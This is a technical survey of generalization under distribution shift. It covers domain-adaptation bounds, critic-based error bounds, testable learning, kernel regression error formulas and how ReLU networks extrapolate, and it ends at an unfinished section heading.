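A bound is vacuous if it excludes no error rate, and Aaronson and colleagues point out that a single pixel can make the Ben-David bound vacuous. In the earlier example, the top-left pixel of every cat and dog photo is red in training and yellow afterwards. The crude rules "always cat" and "cat if the pixel is red, dog if it is yellow" agree on every training photo and disagree on every new one, so ½D is 100 percentage points and the bound allows any error rate.

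D depends on which functions the class contains, not on which one training selected, so it doesn't matter that neither rule can tell a cat from a dog or that the network may ignore the pixel completely. Restricting the class to simple functions doesn't help much, because even the class of linear classifiers includes both rules.

In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification tasks and found all of them vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the terms that allow for sampling error, especially where these interacted with the measure of shift. A newer type of bound, which uses part of the data to determine in advance which models are plausible, was much tighter.

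### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no algorithm can avoid the terms D and λ in general, even if it uses the unlabelled new inputs to choose a function. A small D and a small λ together are enough for learning to succeed. If either condition is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, even under covariate shift, where the correct answer for each input stays the same.

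The main construction places the inputs on a line. Training examples sit at odd positions and all have the label 0, while new inputs sit at even positions. The hypothesis class contains only threshold rules. Because odd and even positions alternate, any threshold splits the two distributions in almost the same proportions, which makes D tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no position occurs in both distributions.

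However, the labels at even positions could all be 0 or all be 1, and the algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever function it outputs, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it does no better than guessing.

The argument also shows a weakness in reweighting when λ is small but D is large. Reweighting is a popular remedy that gives more influence to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 from 0.85 to 0.95 and the label 1 everywhere else. New inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1. The algorithm must choose a threshold and answer 1 below it and 0 above it.

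Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.85, which gives 5% error in training but 100% on the new inputs. Reweighting gives more weight to the last stretch, where the algorithm learns to output 1 and makes no errors. If the new inputs have the label 0 instead, the algorithm receives the same data, but reweighting gives 100% error and ordinary training gives none. Interleaving odd and even positions in the last stretch produces the same reversal without violating covariate shift.

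In these worst cases, labels alternate between neighbouring positions, which real labels seldom do. A tiny change to a cat photo doesn't usually make it a dog photo. But relying on this means assuming more about the world than covariate shift, and the theorems show that some such assumption is unavoidable. The covariate shift assumption alone is little help with photographs, because two photographs almost never match in every pixel, so the learner can't carry a label over from one to the other.

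### Requiring a match only on the features that matter

Aaronson and colleagues replace the condition on D with one that can't fail because of an irrelevant pixel. They begin with the weight ratio, an existing measure of how much rarer something can be in training than in the new data. For each set of inputs that makes up at least a fraction ε of the new distribution, they divide the set's share of the training distribution by its share of the new one. The weight ratio ρ is the smallest such ratio. If snow scenes make up 20% of new photos and 2% of training photos, ρ is at most 0.1.

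Suppose that a function errs on at least a fraction ε of new inputs. Those inputs make up at least ε · ρ of the training distribution, so a large enough training set will probably include some of them and rule the function out. The classical theorem therefore still holds, with ε · ρ in place of ε:

m ≥ (C · d / (ε · ρ)) · log(1 / (δ · ε · ρ)).

With ρ = 0.1, a learner needs slightly more than ten times as many examples as it would without a shift. But yellow pixels never occur in training, so in that example ρ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

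The next step is to require overlap only on the relevant features. Assume that each input has n features and that the true rule depends on at most k of them. The learner also considers only rules that use at most k features. Aaronson and colleagues prove that it needs

m ≥ C · ((d + k log n) / ε) · log(1 / (δε))

examples, where d is now the VC dimension of the rules available for a fixed choice of k features. The term k log n is the price of not knowing which k features matter, and it is a low price. For k = 10, going from a thousand features to a million raises it from about 69 to about 138.

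With probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule that fits the training data then errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs, provided that the features used by either the learned rule or the true rule have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change in any way, because neither rule uses them and so they can't affect how often the two rules disagree.

A model can fail on a new distribution even when the features that the true rule uses are distributed as they were in training. If the correct label is x1 and x2 is 0 throughout training, the rule x1 XOR x2, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, fits the training data perfectly. But it is wrong on every input where x2 is 1, even if the distribution of x1 hasn't changed.

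A learner that prefers fewer features would choose x1 here, but that preference doesn't help against a shortcut that is as simple as the truth. If cows and grass always appear together in training, "grass" and "cow shape" are both one-feature rules that fit the training data. Half of the photos might show cows and half might show grass in both the training data and the new data, but the two might never appear together in the new data. The error of a rule based on grass would then rise from 0% to 100%, although each feature is as common as before. The theorem therefore requires the joint distribution to match, not just the distribution of each feature.

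An approximate match is enough if the learner has more data. When the weight ratio on the relevant features is at least r, the required sample size grows by a factor of slightly more than 1/r.

Noisy labels weaken the result considerably. If no rule fits perfectly, the limit on the new error becomes

(opt + λ) / r + ε,

where opt is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on the training distribution and λ is the same joint error as in the Ben-David bound. In the Californian income experiment, the 102-column model erred on about 12% of Californians and 13% of Texans. Suppose that no rule in the class could do better in either state. Then opt would be 12%, λ would be 25%, and the limit would be at least 37% even with a perfect match. A weight ratio of 0.7 would raise it to 53%, which is worse than guessing.

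### Directions instead of features

Sparsity depends on which features are used to describe the input. The average brightness of a photo is a single quantity, but it depends on every pixel. The first layer of a neural network often computes weighted sums of this kind, so a rule that uses only a few of them may depend on all n original features.

Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a version for rules they call subspace juntas, which depend on k weighted sums of the features. Each sum measures the input along one direction. The distributions must now match along the directions that the learned rule and the true rule use, but they may differ arbitrarily in directions perpendicular to these.

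This generality requires much more data and can even make the VC dimension infinite. For example, a fixed function that alternates between 0 and 1 as its input grows has VC dimension 0 by itself, because the learner has nothing to choose. But if the learner can choose the direction along which to apply the function, the resulting rules can label arbitrarily many points in every possible way.

The theorem is useful only for better-behaved rules, such as those that combine a limited number of polynomial inequalities, which include ReLU networks. The VC dimension of these classes is finite, but the upper bound that Aaronson and colleagues prove grows in proportion to k · n instead of k log n. For ten directions (k) in a million-pixel image (n), this term is ten million instead of 138. They also show that some growth in proportion to n is unavoidable, because even linear classifiers need it.

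### Can anyone check the conditions before deployment?

An engineer can compare a sparse model's features in the old and new data without labels, as with the income records, but confirming that the condition holds is much harder. The features that the true rule uses are unknown unless experts can supply them. Even for the model's own features, the engineer has to compare joint distributions. A hundred yes-or-no features have about 10^30 possible combinations, so most combinations will never appear in any sample.

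The income experiment shows how far a practical check falls short of the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues trained models at 17 penalty strengths, using five random splits of the Californian data. The table gives average accuracy for some of them:

| Columns used | California | Texas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% | 0.7 points |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 0.7 points |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% | 1.2 points |
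| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% | 2.3 points |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% | 4.8 points |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% | 10.3 points |

The difference stayed below one point for every model that used 164 columns or fewer, which is consistent with sparse rules transferring better. But the researchers compared the columns one at a time, not jointly, and they don't know which columns the true rule uses. They say this doesn't verify the condition in their theorems.

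The penalty also shrinks the weights on the columns it doesn't remove. Most of the damage came after the models were already using more than 600 columns, when a weaker penalty added few columns but still allowed larger weights. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from sparsity.

### Searching for a worst-case critic

The Ben-David bound covers every function in a class at once, but an engineer usually wants to know about one trained model. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives a bound for a single trained model, using labelled data from the training distribution and unlabelled data from the new one.

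The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers is their rate of disagreement on the new data minus their rate of disagreement on the training distribution. If one of the two is the true labelling rule, the rate of disagreement is the other's error rate. A model's error on the new data therefore equals its error on the training distribution plus its discrepancy with the true labelling rule. This identity can't yet be used to calculate the error on the new data, because the true labels there are unknown.

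Rosenfeld and Garg use a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The critic is linear and takes as input only the network's internal features or only its logits, the scores that the network gives to each class before choosing one. It represents a simple way the data could be labelled that would make the model accurate on the old data and inaccurate on the new data.

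Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 30% of new ones. The discrepancy is 28 points, so the limit is 33% plus an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 points. This allowance is far smaller than in the Ben-David bound because the calculation involves one model and one critic rather than all pairs of functions.

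The pixel example shows why this bound is less often vacuous. If the network's features don't encode the top-left pixel, the critic can't use it, so yellow pixels don't raise the bound. If the features do encode it, a linear critic can label every yellow-pixel photo "dog". This critic disagrees with a good model on about half of the new photos, which raises the bound to just over 50%.

The bound's only assumption is that the model's discrepancy with the true labels is no larger than its discrepancy with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that this is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The proof alone therefore gives little reason to trust the bound. They defend the assumption by arguing that the critic is chosen to make its discrepancy with the model large, whereas the true labels are not.

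The tests covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. Results are reported separately for domain-adversarial training, which penalises a network if its features reveal whether an input comes from the old or new distribution. In the table, "held" means the true error did not exceed the predicted error, and "gap" is the average distance between the two in percentage points.

| Method | Held, other training | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial | Gap |
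|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic sees all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic sees logits | 98.9% | 14.9 | 75.0% | 9.5 |
| Logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8.9 | 43.3% | 6.4 |
| Estimate from the model's confidence | 28.9% | 6.7 | 13.3% | 8.5 |

The logit version held about as often as its 99% confidence level implies, except on networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, where it failed much more often. Such training makes the assumption less likely to hold. A critic that agrees with the network on old inputs and disagrees on new ones would reveal which inputs are new, so the training suppresses the features that critic needs. The true labels can still disagree with the network in this way because they don't depend on its features.

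One can test the assumption afterwards using labels from the new distribution. Rosenfeld and Garg could prove it almost certainly true in 55.7% of cases when the critic used all features and 25.7% when it used only logits. These figures cover shifts with at least 500 test examples and exclude domain-adversarial training. The test was inconclusive in the remaining cases, and they never found statistical evidence that the assumption was false.

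The choice of input to the critic is a weak point. Giving the critic less information lowers the bound on error and makes it look more useful, but with too little information the bound becomes false, and one can confirm this only with labels. Rosenfeld and Garg found a partial warning sign in how slowly the critic learns.

In a later paper, *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that the critic is too pessimistic where old and new inputs overlap, because it has to both agree and disagree with the model on similar inputs. Reducing the reward for disagreement there gave tighter upper bounds on error that still held reliably in their experiments. They also show that the bound must again include λ if the labelling rule itself changes.

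Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the search can instead produce a critic that is too weak. Gradient descent can't maximise a count of disagreements directly, so researchers train the critic on a smooth substitute. Marchant and colleagues proved that the critic that scores best on the usual substitutes, including those in both earlier papers, does not always have the largest discrepancy. Training with their own substitute gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. A limit calculated from a weaker critic may be too low, and this may not be detectable from the unlabelled data.

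### Algorithms that may decline

Another response to the impossibility results is to let the algorithm refuse. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced, the algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled new data. It then either rejects the new data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. With high probability, two things must hold:

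- If it accepts, the classifier errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs.
- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. The definition assumes nothing about how the new inputs are distributed.

The simplest case is a linear boundary through the origin. Training data determine its angle almost exactly, which leaves a thin wedge of inputs whose correct side is uncertain. The algorithm counts the new inputs that fall into the wedge and can safely accept if there are few, however much the other inputs differ from the training data.

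For more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of features and of products of features. The algorithm rejects if any moment up to some degree k differs noticeably between the two distributions, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the new data. The true rule must lie between two polynomials whose average squared difference is small, and Klivans and colleagues show that such polynomials exist for decision trees and several other classes.

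The computation required rises steeply with k. For example, a thousand features have about 42 billion moments up to degree four. The method also assumes a convenient training distribution, such as one that is a bell curve in every direction. For some classes, including convex sets, any algorithm of this kind provably takes far longer than ordinary learning.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks. The method requires that extreme inputs be rare in training and that labels not be too extreme in either distribution, but it assumes nothing about the new inputs. For networks with one hidden layer of a common type and a suitable bounded training distribution, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Deeper networks take much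 longer. The error bound again includes λ. More importantly for an engineer, the algorithm can certify only a predictor that it has fitted itself by a kernel method, not an existing image classifier.

Rejecting a whole dataset seems wasteful if only some of the inputs are unusual. A stricter framework called PQ learning requires the algorithm to accept or reject each input separately. It may reject only a small fraction of the training distribution, and it must rarely accept a new input that it then misclassifies. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that deciding on whole datasets and deciding on individual inputs are equally hard when nothing is known about the training distribution.

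When the algorithm rejects a dataset, it has detected some difference between the old and new inputs. Their method repeats this test on smaller and smaller regions to separate those that contain almost only new inputs from those where the algorithm accepts.

The equivalence also implies that certification is hard, because PQ learning was already known to be hard. No efficient algorithm can certify even linear classifiers without assumptions about the training distribution, unless a long-standing problem in learning theory has an efficient solution. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle with an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers, but the learner must be able to request the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the new data.

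### A guarantee of success is not a prediction of failure

A low upper bound guarantees low error if its assumptions hold, but a high bound doesn't mean the model will fail. The yellow pixel raises the Ben-David bound to 100%, and a test based on moments would reject the new photos because the pixel's average colour has changed. But a network whose output doesn't depend on that pixel would classify the photos as well as before.

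The Ben-David argument also shows that the new error is at least the old error minus (½D + λ). For a model with 2% error on the training distribution, this lower limit can never exceed 2%, so it can't show that a good model will get worse, however large the shift. No other method whose only new data is unlabelled can show this either, unless it assumes something about the labels.

A more reliable bound can also be a less accurate estimate of the error. Without its sampling allowance, the logit version of Rosenfeld and Garg's bound differed from the true error by an average of 8.9 points instead of 14.9, but it held in only 75.6% of cases instead of 98.9%. An engineer deciding whether a medical system is safe to use would want the looser bound, while someone predicting the size of a failure would want the closer one. For prediction, it would be better still to calculate the expected error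 for a particular training method on particular data, as average-case formulas do for kernel regression.

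## Exact error formulas for kernel models

Kernel regression predicts a number for a new input by comparing the input with the training examples. To estimate the price of a house, for instance, it might compare the house with 500 others that have already sold. A function K, called the kernel, scores how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores:

f(x) = c_1 · K(x, x_1) + c_2 · K(x, x_2) + … + c_P · K(x, x_P),

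where x_1 to x_P are the P training inputs. Training chooses the weights c_1 to c_P to make the squared errors on the training examples small, with a ridge penalty that discourages complicated functions. The kernel itself stays fixed. Finding the weights is therefore a matter of solving linear equations, and the method is simple enough that researchers can calculate its average error.

The method can also classify images if one class is labeled +1 and the other −1. Error then means the average squared difference between prediction and label, not the fraction of wrong answers.

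### Why very wide networks can behave like kernel regression

A neural network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but a small enough change in the weights has a nearly linear effect:

new output ≈ old output + gradient · (change in weights).

The gradient lists how much the output for a given input responds to each weight. If the weights stay close to their random starting values during training, the linear approximation holds throughout, and training the network amounts to linear regression on the gradients. The corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which multiplies the gradients for two inputs entry by entry and adds up the results. Two inputs count as similar if the weight changes that raise the output for one also raise it for the other.

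Very wide networks can meet this condition because they have so many weights. Simon and colleagues explain that each weight changes only negligibly, but together these changes can greatly alter the output. When such a network is trained on squared error in small steps, its final predictions match those of kernel regression with the NTK. The architecture determines the kernel, so a formula for the error of kernel regression also gives the error of these networks. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) comes close to this regime.

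### The average error under a shift

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the error of kernel regression under covariate shift, where the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. The formula gives the average error over training sets of size P drawn from the training distribution.

The formula writes the target function, which gives the correct answer for every input, as a sum of patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions, with target weights a_i. Each pattern φ_i is a function of the input. Over the training distribution, its square averages 1 and its product with any other pattern averages 0. Its eigenvalue η_i measures how readily the kernel learns it. With many common kernels, broad and smooth patterns have large eigenvalues and finely detailed ones have small eigenvalues.

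On average, the trained model reproduces only a share s_i of each pattern:

s_i = P · η_i / (P · η_i + κ), where κ = ridge / (1 − (s_1 + s_2 + …) / P).

Because κ and the shares depend on each other, one has to solve for them together. The model misses the remainder of each pattern, b_i = (1 − s_i) · a_i.

The error formula accounts for the shift through the overlap matrix O. Its entry O_ij is the average of φ_i · φ_j over the new inputs, so calculating it requires no labels. Without a shift, the diagonal entries are 1 and all others are 0. If O_11 is 1.5, the first pattern is stronger in the new data than in training. If O_12 isn't 0, the first two patterns have become correlated.

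Rearranged to separate two sources of error, the formula is

error = Σ O_ij · b_i · b_j + v · (matched error + label noise), where v = (1/P) · Σ O_ii · s_i².

The first sum, over all pairs of patterns, is the error of the average model. It adds up what the model has failed to learn, weighted by how strongly that appears in the new data. The second term arises because a real model is trained on one random sample and so differs from the average model. The matched error is the error without a shift.

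### An example with two patterns

Suppose the target is the sum of two patterns, each with weight 1, and the patterns have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. The model trains on ten noise-free examples with a ridge of 1. Solving the equations gives κ ≈ 1.157. The model learns about 90% of the first pattern and 46% of the second, so b_1 ≈ 0.10 and b_2 ≈ 0.54.

| Test distribution | O_11 | O_22 | Error of the average model | Error from random sampling | Total |
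|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| More of the second pattern | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| More of the first pattern | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 2 in every row, so the target values are as large on average in the new tasks as in the old one. The error falls in the last row because the new data contain less of the pattern that the model has mostly failed to learn. The Ben-David bound, by contrast, can only get worse as the distributions move apart.

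The total error also depends on how the patterns correlate. If both patterns keep their strength but O_12 becomes 0.5, the two leftover errors tend to add up and the total rises to 0.39. With O_12 at −0.5, they partly cancel and the total falls to 0.28.

More training data reduces all of these numbers. With 100 examples, the three totals in the table fall to about 0.009, 0.013 and 0.005. The shifts still raise or lower the error by about half, but the absolute change is small.

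### When mismatched training data are better

Linear regression gives an even simpler result. Suppose that the training inputs vary in M directions, that the test inputs vary equally in those and in other directions, and that there is no label noise and almost no ridge. The formula of Canatar and colleagues then reduces, for P smaller than M, to

error = (1 − P/M) · (share of the target inside the M directions) + (share outside them).

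In one simulation, the target depended on 60 directions, but 40 of these accounted for about 99.5% of it. With 30 training examples, the formula gives an error of 0.50 if the training inputs vary in all 60 directions and 0.25 if they vary only in the 40 important ones. The narrower training data differ more from the test data, but they give a lower error here because the model has less to learn. With 60 examples the order reverses, because the error falls to zero when the inputs vary in all 60 directions but stays at 0.005 when they vary in only 40, however much data one adds.

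The linear case also covers a pixel that never varies in training, like the red one in the cat and dog photos. After the average image is subtracted, a linear kernel model gives that pixel no weight, so turning it yellow doesn't change the predictions. This causes a permanent error if the true rule depends on the pixel, and is harmless otherwise.

### Eights and nines

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. All the images were equally likely in training. For testing, they used the formula to choose how often each image should appear, first to minimise the predicted error and then to maximise it. Images that were common in the first test distribution tended to be rare in the second.

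They then trained networks with three layers and 2,000 units per hidden layer, and ran kernel regression with the matching NTK. Over 35 random trials, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves for all three test distributions, including the unchanged one, and the helpful shift lowered the error as predicted.

This comes closer to an advance prediction than most of the shortcut explanations do, since the formula produced the test distributions and the expected errors before any network was tested on them. But the test was fairly easy, because every test image could have appeared in training and only the images' frequencies changed. The calculation also used the labels of all 1,000 images.

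In a second experiment they fixed the test distribution and optimised the training distribution for a sample of 30 images. The formula favoured typical-looking digits near the centre of their class, and training on these did lower the error. But with larger samples, this distribution could do worse than a more varied one.

### New combinations of familiar parts

The formula gives a number for each case, but it doesn't show which kinds of task a kernel model will fail at. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) works this out for compositional generalization, the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen red circles, red squares and blue circles might have to respond to a blue square.

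They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and a blue square is a worse match than either. Under this assumption, they prove that a kernel model's output is always a sum of values, with one value for each part and one for each combination of parts that occurred together in training. For a coloured shape from the training set, the output is

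value(colour) + value(shape) + value(colour and shape together).

The last value lets the model fit any training data. A new pair has no such value, so the model can only add the values of its two parts. It can therefore succeed on new pairs only if the correct answer is such a sum.

Addition has this form. So does putting things in order: a model that learns A > B and B > C can infer A > C by giving each letter a rank. Sorting things into groups does not. Suppose that A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and that the model must give a high score to pairs from the same group. For pairs it hasn't seen, it needs high scores for AB and DE and low scores for AE and DB. But the scores for AB and DE add up to

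first(A) + second(B) + first(D) + second(E),

and the scores for AE and DB add up to exactly the same thing. The model can't make one total high and the other low, however much data it has or however its kernel weighs the parts.

### Failures on tasks that a kernel model could solve

Even when the right sum exists, training may not find it. Lippl and Stachenfeld name two ways in which this happens.

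The first failure is called a *memorization leak*. Suppose a model learns to add numbers from −4 to 4, each presented as an arbitrary symbol. The training set contains every pair that includes a 0, such as 3 + 0 = 3, but not 3 + 4. The model's internal representation has a strength of 0.4 for each symbol and 0.2 for the pair as a whole. Training favors small weights, so it spreads the answer over all available features in proportion to their strength. Two thirds of the answer to 3 + 0 comes from the symbol 3, and one third comes from a memory of that particular pair. The model has no memory of the pair 3 and 4, so it outputs only two thirds of 7, or about 4.7.

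In general, the model multiplies the correct sum by

m = p · S / (1 + (p − 2) · S),

where S is the strength of a single symbol and p is the number of symbols that occur in training with every other symbol. With S = 0.4, raising p from 1 to 3 raises m from 0.67 to 0.86. Depth makes the leak worse in the long run, because very deep random networks of ReLUs represent only whole combinations. They become look-up tables.

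The second failure is a *shortcut bias*. Each input has a context and two features, and each feature falls into category 1 or 2. The correct answer is the first feature's category in the first context and the second feature's category in the second. A kernel model can represent this rule. In the hardest version of the task, though, the training set omits every input whose first feature is in category 2 and whose second is in category 1. Of the 27 remaining pairs of feature values, 18 have the answer 1 in the first context and 18 have the answer 2 in the second. Guessing from the context alone, with 1 for the first and 2 for the second, is therefore right on two thirds of the training inputs but wrong on every omitted input.

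Kernel models scored either 0% or 100% on the missing inputs, depending on the depth and unit type of the random network behind the kernel. When the training set left out 4 feature pairs instead of 9, the context predicted only 56% of the answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded. Failure is harder to forecast when an architectural detail that hardly affects in-distribution accuracy can determine whether a model succeeds completely or fails completely.

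### Do deep networks fail in the same way?

Lippl and Stachenfeld repeated both tasks with ordinary deep networks, replacing the symbols with pictures of digits or objects. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST's digits, and residual networks and vision transformers (two other common designs) on CIFAR-10's small photographs of objects.

On addition, the networks' answers to new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. The factor moved closer to 1 when the training pairs were more varied and when the two pictures were further apart. In convolutional networks, moving the pictures apart makes the representation of each digit more separate from that of the pair. The effect of distance was much weaker in vision transformers. The theory also implies that it shouldn't matter whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the training range, and this mostly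 held, with one exception at p = 4.

On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest. The theory correctly predicted the direction of this failure, which is some evidence for it because doing worse than chance is surprising. It didn't predict the size of the failure, and Lippl and Stachenfeld acknowledge that they captured qualitative behaviour and provide no quantitative bounds for deep networks. These tests also used only tasks that a kernel model can in principle solve, so they don't show whether deep networks share kernel models' inability to sort things into groups.

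### What a forecaster would have to know

A forecaster needs inputs from the new distribution to use the formula of Canatar and colleagues before deployment, but someone who releases a model to the public usually doesn't have them. The formula also requires all the eigenfunctions, so it takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

The target weights are harder to estimate. Most of the error comes from patterns the model has not learned, and predicting it requires knowing how much the target depends on them. The training labels contain some information about this, but a small sample can't determine thousands of weights. In the MNIST experiments, the weights came from the full labelled set of 1,000 images, while the model was trained on fewer. In practice, an engineer with that many labels would train on all of them. Outside the range of the training data, the weights depend on an assumption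 about how the target function continues.

The derivation is less of a worry. It uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and treats the model's errors as if they followed a bell curve, but Canatar and colleagues found that the resulting formula matched simulations with only a few training examples.

### Networks that change their own kernel

A more basic limit is that kernel models don't learn features. The NTK describes which inputs a network treats as similar before training, and in most useful networks this changes during training. Simon and colleagues call training "lazy" when these similarities stay nearly fixed and "rich" when they change. They illustrate both regimes with a 200-unit network whose output is multiplied by a constant. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved during training even though the error fell. With a multiplier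 of 0.1, the weights grew and turned towards the few directions on which the target depended. A network that learns those directions can need far less data than a kernel model, so kernel formulas often overestimate how many examples a network needs. Out of distribution, a network could do better or worse than a kernel model, since the features it learns may be shortcuts.

One can still describe a network in the rich regime as a kernel machine. A 2020 theorem by Pedro Domingos covers any model trained by gradient descent in very small steps. It expresses the model's output as its initial output plus a sum of contributions from the training examples. Each contribution depends on the similarity between gradients, added up over training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to the randomised training methods used in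 practice. However, one has to train the network to find the kernel, so the formula can explain a prediction the network has already made but cannot forecast one.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, come closer to a forecast. They derive equations for the kernel of an infinitely wide network after it has learned features, and these adapted kernels had lower test error than fixed ones on benchmark datasets. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) applies a similar approach to networks that learn one task and then another, with equations for the kernels of both tasks. In both papers, the kernel depends on the data and the data's effect depends on the kernel, so researchers have to solve the equations numerically. This makes the results much less simple than the fixed-kernel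 formula, in which b_i and O_ij show why the error rises or falls.

### Shifts between tasks

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) calculated the error of this in-context learning when the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

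In their model, each input is a series of example pairs (x, y) followed by a new x. Within a series, y is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of x, plus noise, and the network has to infer the weights from the examples. Each set of weights is a task, and the training and test tasks may favour different directions. Letey and colleagues obtained an exact error formula for a simplified, linear version of the transformer's attention mechanism, in the limit of large dimensions and datasets. The formula adds a term for the problem's general difficulty to a term for how poorly the test tasks align with what the network could learn from the training tasks. The second term plays much the same role as the overlap matrix.

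The formula agreed with simulations in 120 dimensions. It predicts that training on a greater variety of tasks lowers the error when the test tasks resemble the training tasks, but can raise it when the test tasks lie in directions that were weakly represented in training. As in kernel regression, matching the training distribution to the test distribution isn't always best. The alignment measure also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers, although these too were trained only on linear regression problems. The result does not yet cover language models that learn a task from ordinary text.

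### The argument for average-case theory

Simon and colleagues see the kernel results as part of a larger programme they call *learning mechanics*. They want a theory that starts from the known equations of training, describes aggregate quantities such as test error, and makes numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They explicitly prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds, which must allow for functions that training would rarely produce.

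Their strongest practical example is choosing the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. Theory about the infinite-width limit shows how to scale a network so that the best learning rate for a small model is nearly the best for a large one. They acknowledge that although a language model's error falls along a regular curve as its size and training data grow, no theory can reliably predict how steep that curve will be. None of their ten open problems is specifically about distribution shift.

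*Quick Paper Review*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that learning mechanics has mostly "retrodicted" phenomena, deriving them after people had observed them, and has had little practical use. It accepts the scaling rules for learning rates as an exception but says engineers could have found them by experiment or from toy models. The criticism is serious by the standards of prediction and accommodation. It seems too strong for kernel regression, where the formula specified new test distributions and the errors that networks would make on them, but it is much harder to answer for large language models.

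A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* suggested that if a sophisticated theory of learning explains so little about the best current models, the missing piece may be a theory of data. The reviewer doubted that such a theory would be any more useful and pointed out that generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock doesn't generalize from any amount of data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the area who is sympathetic to the programme, also reports finding no satisfying theory of data so far.

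The kernel formula gives the commenter's view some support. Theory almost completely describes how a wide network in the lazy regime learns, because the architecture determines the kernel and the kernel determines how training responds to any dataset. But calculating the error also requires the target weights and the overlap matrix, both of which depend on the data.

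## How networks extrapolate far from their training data

Even without the target weights and the overlap matrix, a forecaster can partly predict from the architecture alone what a network will output far outside the range of its training data.

### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A ReLU unit adds a constant called a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs, then replaces negative results with zero. With one input, its graph is flat on one side of a bend and a sloped straight line on the other. A network with one hidden layer adds up such graphs, so its own graph consists of straight segments, with at most one bend per unit. Beyond the outermost bend on either side, the graph continues in a straight line forever.

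Deeper networks with many inputs behave in much the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a single linear formula within each. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the output changes linearly with distance.

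This argument applies to any weights, so it doesn't determine how far away the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that training usually leaves the last bend close to the data. They proved that the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and that the difference from that constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, that are wide enough to behave like kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel.

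Their experiments used ordinary networks, with more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each network, they chose 5,000 random directions and recorded 100 outputs along each, starting at the edge of the training data. They then fitted a straight line to the outputs in each direction. In more than 96% of cases, the fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means the outputs lie exactly on the line.

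### A network that learns x squared

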